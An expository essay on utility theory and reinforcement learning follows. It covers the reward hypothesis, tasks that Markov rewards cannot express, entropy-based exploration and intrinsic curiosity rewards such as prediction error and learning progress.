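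Piper's chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* describes a man, Sylvester, who wants to be a dentist, a poet and rich. He works out that dentistry would make him happier overall. Then he finds himself writing poems, going to readings, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his patients. He regrets the cavities he won't fill and the cruises he won't take. A defender of the model could say that his priorities must have changed, or that writing poetry isn't a genuine action of his. Piper replies that it is plainly an action, and that Sylvester knows he is giving up happiness for it. If every such case counts as a change of priorities, no action could conflict with the agent's ranking of his ends.

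Piper uses cases like this to argue that the claim that people maximise utility can be consistent only if it is vacuous or limited in scope. She assumes that maximising utility is itself an end, which an agent has to rank against her other ends. If the agent ranks it above them, she must have been able to rank it lower. But if it governs all her choices by definition, she could not have ranked it lower, so Piper concludes that the idea is inconsistent.

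This part of the argument is less convincing than Sylvester's case, because decision theorists can deny that maximising utility is an end. Dreier thinks the advice to maximise expected utility is misleading for a similar reason. An agent who obeys the axioms is already following it, and one who doesn't has no utility function to maximise. The painter wants to paint, and her utility function describes how much she wants that compared with other things, but isn't itself another thing she wants. This reply avoids inconsistency but doesn't answer the charge of vacuity.

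The best answer to the charge of vacuity is to restrict which utility functions count. *A simple toy coherence theorem* does this by letting only final states have value. Values assigned to final states can then explain all of an agent's choices if those choices are consistent, but not otherwise. Suppose a captain heads for Lisbon from one island and for Cadiz from another, though she could reach both ports from either island. Unless she is indifferent between the ports, no utility function over ports can explain her choices. A utility function over histories could, because the voyages differ, so the restriction gives the result its content.

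Restricting value to final states would also exclude Clara and the painter, but other restrictions are possible. A function over histories can be simple. Clara's has three parts: 10 for port, a value for landfalls that shrinks by a fifth each time, and a penalty per day. It predicts that she will turn home after the fifth landfall, accept short rations if they make another voyage possible, and refuse to let anyone put her straight into port. If she did otherwise, the function would be wrong. Shah's function fits whatever the agent does because it is filled in after she has acted or copied from her complete policy. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* and MacDermott's measure both rely on this difference in assessing whether a utility function is useful for prediction.

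The same test applies to Sylvester. If his priorities have really changed, he should turn down a pill that would take away his urge to write, and he shouldn't ask a friend to lock up his notebooks. If he takes the pill, that is evidence against the explanation that he now values poetry most. So "his priorities changed" is vacuous only if we draw no predictions from it.

Simplicity does not guarantee that a utility function is correct, though. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood imagines defining "prefers" to mean "expects more money from". Preferences in this sense automatically satisfy axioms such as transitivity, but they lose their connection with rational choice. If rational people always chose what they "preferred", they would never pay more for insurance than its expected payout. Similarly, if "prefers" meant "expects more landfalls from", even a painter who gets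 seasick would "prefer" the long voyage. A utility function for an open-ended goal must be simple enough that it could misdescribe a person, and it must also describe her accurately.

### Pursuits that are hard to compare

Suppose a survey ship offers the painter a year's work drawing coastal plants, which would keep her away from her own canvases. She doesn't prefer either year to the other, but she isn't indifferent between them, because an extra hundred pounds from the ship's owners wouldn't make her prefer the voyage. If she were indifferent, an extra penny would be enough. Her preferences are incomplete, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply to her.

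Open-ended pursuits seem especially likely to produce gaps like this. Someone choosing between two ways of delivering grain can compare their costs because the result is the same, but a year in the studio and a year at sea have no common result. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example from public policy, and questions whether a person must be able to compare making two more people literate with helping two more people reach sixty.

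Whether the gap is a problem depends on what "preference" means. If preferences are just what people choose, the painter's preferences are complete, because she will have to do something next year. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, and a person may not have made that judgement. Many of these theorists deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and require only that the painter could fill in the gaps without breaking the other requirements, such as transitivity.

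This suggests modelling her with a set of utility functions, one for each acceptable way of filling the gaps. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. All of them might rank a year of oils above a year of printmaking, but they differ on whether going to sea is better than staying at home. Sen adds that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. In his sense, maximising requires only that no available option is better than the one she picks. She therefore maximises whether she goes to sea or stays at home, although she has no best option.

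A sceptic could try to exploit the gaps in her preferences. The painter swaps her year in the studio for the ship, then swaps the ship for a year in the same studio with a leaking roof, since in each case she thinks neither option is better. She now has a leaking roof when she could have had a dry one. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses. For example, the painter could refuse any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the dry studio, she would keep the ship. Her choices would depend on what she had given up as well as on what was available, which is reasonable for someone whose outcomes include the past.

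Wedgwood defends the utility function differently, by distinguishing two views of utility. On the formalist view, a utility function only redescribes how someone ranks her options, so if the ranking has a gap, no single function represents it. On the realist view, how strongly she prefers something is a psychological fact, which a utility function could measure even where the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists. Realism may help with options she has never thought about, but it does little for the studio and the ship, which she has compared at length. If each had a utility, either one would be higher or the two would be equal, and she denies both.

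### Wanting not to maximise

Some artists would dislike the idea of being maximisers. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a person with an extreme version of this attitude, who wants not to maximise expected utility. She also likes apples, but less strongly, and the two desires are independent. She has to choose between an apple and a banana.

Suppose having the apple is worth 1 to her, and not maximising expected utility is worth 2. If the apple alone had the highest expected utility, taking it would be worth 1 and taking the banana would be worth 2, so the banana would have the highest expected utility. If the banana alone had the highest, taking the apple would be worth 3 and taking the banana nothing, so the apple would have the highest. If they were equal, she would be maximising either way, and the apple would still be worth 1 more than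 the banana. All three cases lead to a contradiction, so Schwarz concludes that at least one of her options has no well-defined expected utility. He thinks the argument would still work with weaker assumptions, for instance if her dislike of maximising were no stronger than her desire for the apple.

This is a problem for anyone who wants decision theory to accept all ultimate desires. Shah's recipe still works on her in the as-if sense. If she takes the banana, some function assigns 1 to taking it. But that function leaves out the desire that caused the problem, so it doesn't describe what she wants. Her case also somewhat supports the "limited in scope" side of Piper's dilemma, since at least one possible desire falls outside the theory.

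Few painters or explorers have that desire. It causes trouble because it refers to expected utility itself, which a love of painting does not. Even a painter who hates calculation usually objects only to making decisions by calculating, and a utility function can assign a high number to histories in which she paints without calculating, as it can to the dancer's spontaneous evenings.

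## What a reward signal can and cannot express

A utility function over histories can score a voyage once it is over, but a reward function has to score it step by step. For some goals, the utility function is easy to turn into a reward function. Bruno, the captain who dislikes days at sea, could receive 10 on reaching port and lose 0.2 each day. His total for the four-day voyage would be 9.2, the same as his utility.

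Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which conditions a goal has to meet for this to be true.

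"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over gambles between histories. The goal needs no finishing point, because the paper compares policies by the histories they produce up to a given length. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the agent always likes its histories at least as much. Suppose one explorer maps a new bay every day and another maps one every second day, both forever. Both would map infinitely many bays, but the faster explorer is always ahead from the second day on, so someone who wants more bays prefers her policy.

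If the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and Bowling and colleagues turn it into a reward. Let h be the history so far and t the next transition, meaning one observation and the action that follows it. The reward for t is the amount it adds to the utility of the history:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h with t added at the end. If a history is worth 0 at the start, 3 after one step, 4 after two and 9 after three, the rewards are 3, 1 and 5, which add up to 9. The intermediate values always cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history. So if the painter's preferences satisfy the axioms, a reward can express her wish to paint the canvas herself.

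The cancelling matters when the goal is to get better at something. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries to beat her time from the day before. If she is rewarded for every improvement and not penalised for slowing down, her best plan is to slow down and improve repeatedly. Penalising slower days removes the incentive to do this, but the rewards and penalties then cancel, so only her overall improvement counts. That suits someone who wants to be fast better than someone who enjoys improving.

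The drawback of Bowling and colleagues' formula is that the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it. Computing the reward may require remembering the whole history, which neither the agent nor an observer is likely to do. For example, someone might need to know every stroke the painter has made to reward her next one.

### Rewards that ignore the past

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which needs no memory of earlier steps. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories A and B, and put the same transition t in front of both. The axiom requires that

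u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1, which may differ from one transition to another. Starting with t may shrink the difference between the two histories by a fixed factor, but it can't affect their comparison in any other way. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom in terms of gambles, so that it is a condition on preferences and doesn't assume a utility function. They prove that an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ give

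u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Because the discount can vary, this covers more goals than it might seem to. Clara, the captain for whom each landfall was worth 80 per cent as much as the one before, meets the axiom if landfalls are all she cares about. Each landfall gives her 1 and multiplies the value of all later ones by 0.8, so r is 1 and γ is 0.8. But a discount shrinks everything that comes later. If she also loses 0.2 for each day at sea, a day at sea after the fifth landfall would subtract only about 0.07, although she minds it as much as ever. This is why the fuller model of Clara needed a running count of landfalls.

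Valuing novelty violates the axiom. Suppose an agent wanders through a house, and the utility of a history is the number of different rooms the agent has seen. The histories "kitchen" and "attic" are each worth 1. If both are preceded by a visit to the kitchen, "kitchen, kitchen" is still worth 1, but "kitchen, attic" is worth 2. The difference in utility rises from 0 to 1, which no discount can produce because 0 multiplied by any discount is still 0.

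A Markov reward must be the same for entering the attic whether or not the agent has been there before. If the reward is 1 for every visit, the agent can collect it for ever by going in and out.

The usual way to make a reward for visiting new rooms Markov is to include a list of visited rooms in what the agent observes. A reward of 1 for entering a room that isn't on the list then depends only on the latest observation and action. But the list greatly increases the number of possible situations. In a house with 10 rooms, the agent can be in any of the 10, and each of the other 9 may or may not be on its list, which makes 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 situations instead of 10. With 20 rooms there are more than ten million. An agent that learned about each situation separately would have to relearn the way from the kitchen to the hall for every possible list. In practice, learning algorithms usually generalise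 between similar situations. This reduces how much they have to learn, but they may generalise incorrectly.

Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer who observes more than the agent does and gives it the reward. This designer could keep the list of visited rooms, so the agent wouldn't have to work out its own reward. But the agent would still need some memory of where it has been to head for the rooms it hasn't seen.

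This repair suits explorers, because a chart is a list of the places they have visited. It is less clear what the painter's list would contain, because whether her next picture is new to her depends on how it resembles all her earlier ones. There may be no summary of those pictures that is much more compact than the pictures themselves.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Before Bowling and colleagues, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had approached the problem through behaviour. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and has to write a reward function that conveys it. They consider three notions of a task:

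- a set of acceptable policies;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

For each of these, they prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. A simple example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Alice would be happy for Bob to go north every time, or east every time, but doesn't want him to mix the two. No Markov reward makes the four single-direction policies better than all the others.

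Their two-state example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms. In each room it presses a red or a blue button, and either button sends it to the other room. If it always presses the same button in a given room, it has four possible policies: red-red, red-blue, blue-red and blue-blue. Alice accepts all of them except blue-blue, and wants a reward that makes those three equally good and blue-blue worse.

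Suppose an agent presses a red or a blue button in each of two rooms, and every policy except blue-blue is acceptable. If red-red and red-blue are equally good, the two buttons must earn the same reward in the second room. If red-red and blue-red are equally good, the buttons must also earn the same reward in the first room. Blue-blue then earns as much as the other policies, so any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal makes blue-blue optimal too.

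Alice can avoid this by requiring only that the acceptable policies earn more than the unacceptable one. She can then give 1 for red and 0 for blue. Red-red earns 2 on each round trip, red-blue and blue-red earn 1, and blue-blue earns 0.

That compromise fails if Alice wants the robot to press a different colour in each room. Whatever rewards she chooses, red-blue and blue-red together earn as much as red-red and blue-blue together, since each pair includes every button in every room once. So red-blue and blue-red can't both earn more than red-red and blue-blue. Whether a button adds variety depends on what the robot pressed before. According to Bowling and colleagues, this task violates their fifth axiom. The repair is again to change the observation, this time by showing the robot which button it pressed last.

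Tasks that no Markov reward can express are common, at least in small artificial environments. Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each measurement, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express. The more the acceptable policies differed from each other, the fewer sets a Markov reward could express. They warn that this trend may not hold in other environments, and random sets are not much like tasks that people care about. Still, open-ended pursuits seem to allow many different ways of carrying on. There are many good ways to spend a year exploring, for example, and they may have little in common. If the trend holds for such pursuits, a Markov reward is less likely to be able to express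 them.

The answer also depends on how much the reward has to convey. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy with one fixed action in each state is optimal under some Markov reward. Like Shah's recipe, this tells us little because such a reward is so easy to construct. Skalse and Abate instead require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learning agent rarely finds the best policy and should at least prefer better attempts to worse ones. They find that, by this standard, a Markov reward can express almost none of the tasks in three large families.

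When a goal combines several objectives, a single Markov reward can rank policies in the right order only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose a painter judges her year by whichever went worse, her drawing or her work in oils. What she should do today depends on which has had less attention so far, but a Markov reward does not take that history into account. A weighted sum would give an hour of drawing the same credit even if she had done nothing else for months.

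Skalse and Abate's result on risk also applies to diminishing returns. If two Markov rewards put all trajectories in the same order, their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more. So if one Markov reward counts bays, no other Markov reward can have a total that grows like the logarithm of the first one's total. A logarithm like this would roughly describe the preferences of an explorer who values each new bay less than the last. Skalse and Abate use a fixed discount throughout, so their setting excludes the variable discount that handled Clara's landfalls.

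Skalse and Abate call the remaining family modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. A cautious captain likewise wants a route home, even if she never uses it. If the sea is already charted, a designer could list every place from which there is no way back and penalise the agent for going there. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward always exists for a known environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task didn't really depend on what the agent could do. An explorer's environment is unknown by definition, so the designer can't list these places in advance.

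These tasks may still be learnable, even though they can't be given to an ordinary algorithm as a single Markov reward. Skalse and Abate point to specialised algorithms that already solve some tasks in each family, including ones that track several rewards at once.

### The dispute over a single number

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis in *Reward is Enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward, and that maximising reward could lead to artificial general intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a single number is not enough, and that agents should receive a vector with a separate number for each objective.

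Silver and his co-authors say that one reward can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that some good compromises are not optimal under any weights. Suppose the painter can spend the year producing only 10 drawings, only 10 oils, or, because switching takes time, 4 of each. If a drawing counts for w and an oil for 1 − w, the mixed year scores 4. One of the other plans always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights favours the mixed year.

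This objection applies to adding up the objectives, which a single reward number doesn't require. Using Bowling and colleagues' formula, a designer could reward the painter only when the smaller of her two totals rises. The mixed year would then have a total reward of 4, and the other years 0. The reward is still one number at each step, but it depends on what she has already done.

A captain might be willing to give up any number of landfalls for the slightest gain in her crew's safety. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single number cannot, in general, represent a strict order of priority like hers. Her priorities violate the continuity axiom, because no gamble between a safer voyage and a more dangerous one would be exactly as good to her as the safer voyage with one fewer landfall.

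Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single signal could combine all of an animal's drives. Animals have separate drives for food, water, company and much else, and they must respond to pain immediately but can ignore hunger for hours. The conclusion seems too strong, since a signal that depended on the state of the body could weight pain heavily at one moment and hunger at another. Their argument about changing goals is more persuasive. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its priorities change, but one that has seen only the total reward has no record of what each objective contributed. A painter whose interest moves from colour to line, for example, would benefit from separate records. There is less disagreement about learning, since Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge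 and to imitate others.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, take a milder position. They count the reward hypothesis as one of their dogmas, but say that it doesn't really deserve the name and has led to much of the field's success. They object that anyone who uses a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, often without noticing. Completeness, for example, rules out incomparable goals, like the painter's year in the studio and her year at sea. They want researchers to consider other ways of describing goals, including open-ended ones.

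Researchers tend to treat learning as a search for the solution to a task, after which the agent can stop. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call this another dogma, and would rather study agents that keep adapting. The standard mathematical model encourages the dogma because it always contains at least one optimal policy, and an agent that has found one has nothing left to learn. But they quote a textbook in which Sutton and Andrew Barto point out that an agent can always be trying to increase its reward without ever reaching the maximum. So a reward signal doesn't force learning to end, though a fixed task in a small, unchanging world may well do.

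Abel and Ho's overview compares Markov reward with ten other ways of stating a goal and lists eight of them as more expressive. These include limits on separate quantities, formulas about the order of events, short programs that compute a reward, and the satisficing that Dora used to choose her voyages. They also mention a 2025 method by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues for goals such as keeping a total within a range, which is closer to Dora's attitude than maximising is. The extra expressiveness can make computation harder. With a Markov reward, an algorithm can calculate the value of a situation from the values of those that may come next, and many standard methods rely on this. Abel and Ho list the computational advantages of satisficing as unknown.

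### Spreading time evenly

Counting new rooms also falls short as a model of an open-ended goal because the agent is finished once it has seen all 10 rooms. A goal of dividing its time equally among them would keep it moving.

Researchers state goals like this in terms of the occupancy measure, the share of time that a policy spends in each state or, in a finer version, on each action in each state. An agent's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, each multiplied by the share of time the agent spends on it. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how to convert any policy into its occupancy measure, and any occupancy measure that the environment allows into a policy.

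Suppose the house has only a kitchen and an attic, and the agent spends a share x of its time in the kitchen. If the reward is a in the kitchen and b in the attic, its average reward is ax + b(1 − x). This is linear in x, so the agent does best by spending all its time in the room with the higher reward. If the rewards are equal, every division of time is equally good. No choice of a and b makes an equal division the single best one.

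Entropy is a measure of spread that does favour an equal division. For two rooms it is

H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

The entropy of how an agent divides its time between two rooms is 0 if it stays in one room, about 0.33 if it spends nine-tenths of its time there, and at its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, if it spends half its time in each.

With two rooms, a designer could avoid the problem by rewarding the agent for leaving whichever room it is in, so that it alternates. This fails for three rooms in a row, with the kitchen in the middle, if the agent has to move to a neighbouring room at each step. The agent should go left and right from the kitchen equally often, but any Markov reward that makes the two moves equally good also makes it just as good to go left every time and never see the room on the right. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021)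 proves the general point. Under any fixed reward, some policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal, but for goals such as maximum entropy there are environments where no such policy is optimal.

The agent can reach the right balance by remembering which side it visited last, or by tossing a coin each time it is in the kitchen. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) uses a known result that for any policy that relies on memory, a policy without memory, possibly one that chooses at random, has the same occupancy measure. Random choice can therefore replace memory when only the share of time spent in each place matters, although counting new rooms did require memory.

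Hazan and colleagues find a policy with nearly maximum entropy by changing the reward as the agent's behaviour changes. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how much time the current policy spends in each state.
2. Set the reward for each state to the rate at which entropy would rise if the agent spent a little more time there.
3. Find a policy that does well under this reward, using an ordinary reinforcement learning method.
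4. Mix the new policy into the old one with a small weight.

In the two-room house, suppose the agent starts by spending 90 per cent of its time in the kitchen. Apart from a constant that makes no difference, the reward for a room is minus the logarithm of its share, so the reward is 0.11 for the kitchen and 2.30 for the attic. The best response is to stay in the attic. If the algorithm adopted that policy completely, the next round would send the agent back to the kitchen. If it gives the new policy a weight of one-tenth, the kitchen's share falls to 81 per cent, and the rewards become 0.21 and 1.66. As this continues, the shares approach one half, where the reward for each room is 0.69. A room the agent had never visited would have an infinite reward, so Hazan and colleagues slightly alter the entropy formula to prevent this. They prove that the algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the maximum,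 given enough rounds.

Zahavy and colleagues extend the idea to convex reinforcement learning, where the goal can be to maximise any concave function of the occupancy measure. A function is concave if its value for an even blend of two occupancy measures is always at least the average of its values for the two. (The name "convex" comes from the equivalent problem of minimising a convex function.) Special cases include maximising ordinary reward, staying within limits, matching an expert's pattern of behaviour and learning a set of varied skills.

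"Reward is enough for convex MDPs" describes the problem as a game between two players. One sets the rewards after looking at what the agent has done so far, and the other finds a policy that does well under them. If both play well enough, the average of all the policies approaches the best one. The title is compatible with the paper's proof that no fixed reward will work, because the rewards in the game keep changing.

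More recent work makes these methods more practical. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) deals with agents that must explore widely while staying within safety or resource limits, which earlier entropy methods couldn't guarantee. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives guarantees for concave goals when the agent must learn how its environment works, provided the environment has a suitable mathematical structure.

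However, the occupancy measure is an average over everything that might happen, so it doesn't show how an agent divides its time within a single life. If the goal is to maximise the measure's entropy, an agent that tossed a coin, went to one of the two rooms and stayed there forever would score almost as well as one that kept moving between them. The mixed policy that Hazan and colleagues' algorithm returns also starts with a random choice, picking one of its component policies and following it from then on.

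This also means that no utility function over histories can express the goal. A life spent in the kitchen scores 0, and so does a life spent in the attic, but a coin toss between them scores ln 2. This violates the independence axiom, as did the explorer's preference not to know whether she would find cliffs or dunes. A reward that depends on the history can't express the goal either, because it only divides up the utility of that history.

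Most people who want a varied life want variety within that life. We can model them by giving each history a utility equal to the entropy of its shares of time. The coin toss is then worth 0, and moving between the rooms is worth ln 2. This goal satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but it breaks the fifth axiom just as counting rooms does. The histories "kitchen" and "attic" are both worth 0, but after an earlier visit to the kitchen they are worth 0 and ln 2, so the agent again needs to remember where it has been.

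Even within one life, equal shares are a strange goal for an explorer, because they give a broom cupboard as much time as a library. Hazan and colleagues' method also works if the designer sets a different target, such as ten hours in the library for every minute in the cupboard, but then someone has to know what the rooms are and how interesting each one is before the exploring starts. Equal shares would be hopeless for the painter, because if the states were all the possible arrangements of paint on a canvas, a policy that spread its time evenly over them would produce almost nothing but smears.

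## Curiosity and learning as rewards the agent computes for itself

An agent could judge for itself how interesting each room is by how much it learns there. Learning may matter to it only as a means to other things, or for its own sake.

### Exploring as a means

Suppose an agent has two levers. The first gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. The agent has never tried the second, and believes it has a 0.3 probability of giving a reward of 1 on every pull and a 0.7 probability of never giving any. One pull of the second lever has an expected reward of only 0.3, but if it gives a reward, the agent can keep pulling it.

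With n pulls left, staying with the familiar lever earns 0.6n. If the agent tries the new lever first, it has a 0.3 chance of earning n. It also has a 0.7 chance of earning nothing on that pull and 0.6 on each of the others. The expected total is

0.3n + 0.7 × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.72n − 0.42

With three pulls left, this comes to 1.74, less than the 1.8 from the familiar lever. With four it comes to 2.46, slightly more than the familiar lever's 2.4, so the experiment is worthwhile with four or more pulls left.

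The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do on its other goals after learning something. Here it is 0.12 for each pull that remains after the experiment, because the agent has a 0.3 chance of gaining an extra 0.4 per pull. The experiment lowers the expected payout by 0.3, so it is worth doing only if at least three pulls remain afterwards. After one try the agent has nothing more to learn about the lever, so it has no reason to experiment again.

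Such an agent may reasonably remain ignorant. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating brings a reward of 21. Crawling to a neighbouring bush carries a penalty of 5, and the bush has only a one in ten chance of being better food. A caterpillar that cares enough about the future should check the bush, since it can stay there if the food is better and otherwise return to the weed permanently. One that discounts the future heavily should eat where it is, even though it may never find the best food.

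Suppose the agent also values learning itself, and finding out how the lever works is worth 0.5 to it. With one pull left, the new lever is worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the agent tries it even though it will never be able to use what it learns. This choice shows that it doesn't treat learning only as a means. But this agent, too, has nothing left to learn about the lever after one try, so its learning can stay open-ended only if there are always new levers to try.

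### Four ways to score curiosity

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own learning or experience. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at each step as

r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

where rᵉ comes from the environment, such as points in a game, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much it counts. Ady and colleagues note that some designers leave out rᵉ, so that the agent has only its curiosity to go on.

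"Intrinsic" here describes how the reward arises, not whether anyone values the learning for its own sake. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, traces the idea to psychologists who noticed in the 1950s that animals would work at puzzles unprompted, or learn a response that only turned on a light. He finds "for its own sake" useful as an intuition but too vague as a definition, so he defines intrinsic motivations by their ability to drive an agent to acquire knowledge and skills without any extrinsic motivation. In a robot, the benefit comes later, when its user gives it work to do. In a competition he describes, a simulated robot arm first plays freely with some objects and then has to recreate arrangements of them that the judges choose. The robot's curiosity is a means to an end for its user, even if the robot has no other goal while it plays.

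Four common kinds of intrinsic reward are:

| Reward | Formula | What it favours | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | ‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s′)‖² | Observations the agent predicts badly | Random noise stays unpredictable for ever |
| Information gain | H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after) | Observations that make the agent more certain | Beliefs about a complex world are hard to represent and update |
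| Learning progress | Error before learning − error after | Activities at which the agent is improving | Errors can stay level while the agent is learning |
| Empowerment | log q(g \| s₀, s) − log p(g \| s₀) | A wide range of skills with recognisably different results | It can be high where there is nothing left to learn |

In the formula for prediction error, s′ is the next state, φ(s′) is a summary of its features, and φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of that summary. Information gain is the fall in the entropy, H, of the agent's beliefs. Before trying the new lever, the agent gives the two possibilities probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so the entropy is 0.61. Afterwards the agent is certain and the entropy is 0, so the first pull earns 0.61 and later pulls earn nothing.

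Empowerment is an agent's ability to control its environment and to sense that control. The formula in the table comes from Variational Intrinsic Control, a 2016 system that Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*. The agent starts in state s₀, chooses a skill g and ends in state s. The probability of choosing that skill is p, and q is the agent's estimate, based on where it started and ended, of the probability that it used that skill. If it chooses equally among four skills that lead to four different rooms, each earns log 1 − log ¼ = 1.39. If two of the skills lead to the same room, the agent can't tell which of them it used, and each of those two earns only log ½ − log ¼ = 0.69. In practice, such systems sometimes settle on a few skills even though the formula gives higher rewards for variety.

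Baldassarre points out that empowerment measures a property of the environment or of the agent's actions, not what the agent knows. An explorer who cared only about empowerment would therefore choose a familiar harbour with many routes out over an uncharted bay with only one.

### The noisy television

A well-known weakness of using prediction error as a reward is that an agent can keep earning it from noise it can't learn to predict. Suppose a television in a maze shows a black or white screen at random at each step. If black counts as 0 and white as 1, the agent's best prediction is always 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. In an unfamiliar corridor elsewhere in the maze, the agent's error is 1 on its first visit and halves with each further visit.

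1. At first the corridor earns 1 and the television 0.25, so the agent explores the corridor.
2. As it learns what the corridor looks like, its reward there falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125.
3. The television still earns 0.25, because no amount of watching helps the agent predict the next screen.
4. From the fourth visit on, the television earns more than the corridor, so the agent goes back to the television and stays there.

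Other corridors might earn more, but the agent would have to leave the television to find them.

Hou and colleagues explain the failure as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with experience, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains. A reward based on prediction error encourages the agent to seek out both. Reversing the reward doesn't help, because an agent rewarded for accurate predictions may sit in front of a blank wall, as Lidayan and colleagues note.

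Learning progress is meant to avoid the problem by rewarding the fall in error, not the error itself. Successive visits to the corridor earn 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while the television earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The corridor earns more as long as the agent has anything left to learn there. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with proposing this in 1991. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues developed a version that divides what a robot can sense and do into regions and estimates how fast its errors are falling in each. According to Ady and colleagues, the robot dog in that work moved on to increasingly difficult situations without anyone directing it.

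Progress is harder to measure than the example suggests, because some random observations happen to be closer to the prediction than others. An agent that makes a large error on one screen and a small one on the next may seem to have learned something. Hou and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the average error that the previous version of the agent's model would have made. The reward is this predicted error minus the actual error of the current model. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the reward is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information. They measure errors on a logarithmic scale, so halving a small error gives the same reward as halving a large one.

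### Experiments with curious agents

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, introduced by Deepak Pathak and colleagues in 2017, is one of two designs from the late 2010s that became the usual points of comparison. It rewards the agent for errors in predicting selected features of its view, rather than every detail. The module learns which features to predict by working out which action the agent took from the views before and after it. Features that the agent can't affect don't help with this, so the module learns to ignore them. This stops the agent from earning rewards by watching a television that plays by itself, but the agent can still earn them by changing the channel with a remote control, because pressing the button changes the picture.

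Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation in 2018. A neural network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, f(s′), and the agent trains a second network, f̂, to reproduce them. The intrinsic reward is the second network's error, |f(s′) − f̂(s′)|². This error is small for the kinds of observation the network has often seen and large for new ones, so it measures novelty without counting visits. Static can still attract such an agent because it keeps producing new pictures. Ady and colleagues cite this work among the methods that achieved record scores in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for being hard to explore.

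More recent work has concentrated on noise. Hou and colleagues tested their version of learning progress in noisy environments based on pictures of handwritten digits, a three-dimensional maze and Atari games. They report that its reward settles faster than the rewards of earlier methods, and that agents using it explore more of the maze and score more points in Atari.

Blad and colleagues question whether falling error is the right sign of progress at all. A neural network's error may stay level for a long time and then drop abruptly, or rise shortly before its performance improves. Learning progress would misread the plateau as learning nothing and the rise as forgetting. They propose watching the network's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each observation pushes the parameters in some direction, and a running average of these pushes is called the momentum. Noise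 pushes in inconsistent directions that cancel out, while something learnable keeps pushing the same way. Their reward is

rⁱ = (1/√d) × Σ |gᵢmᵢ / sᵢ|

where d is the number of parameters, gᵢ is the new observation's push on parameter i, mᵢ is the momentum, and sᵢ adjusts for differences in scale. An observation scores highly if it strongly affects parameters that are already changing.

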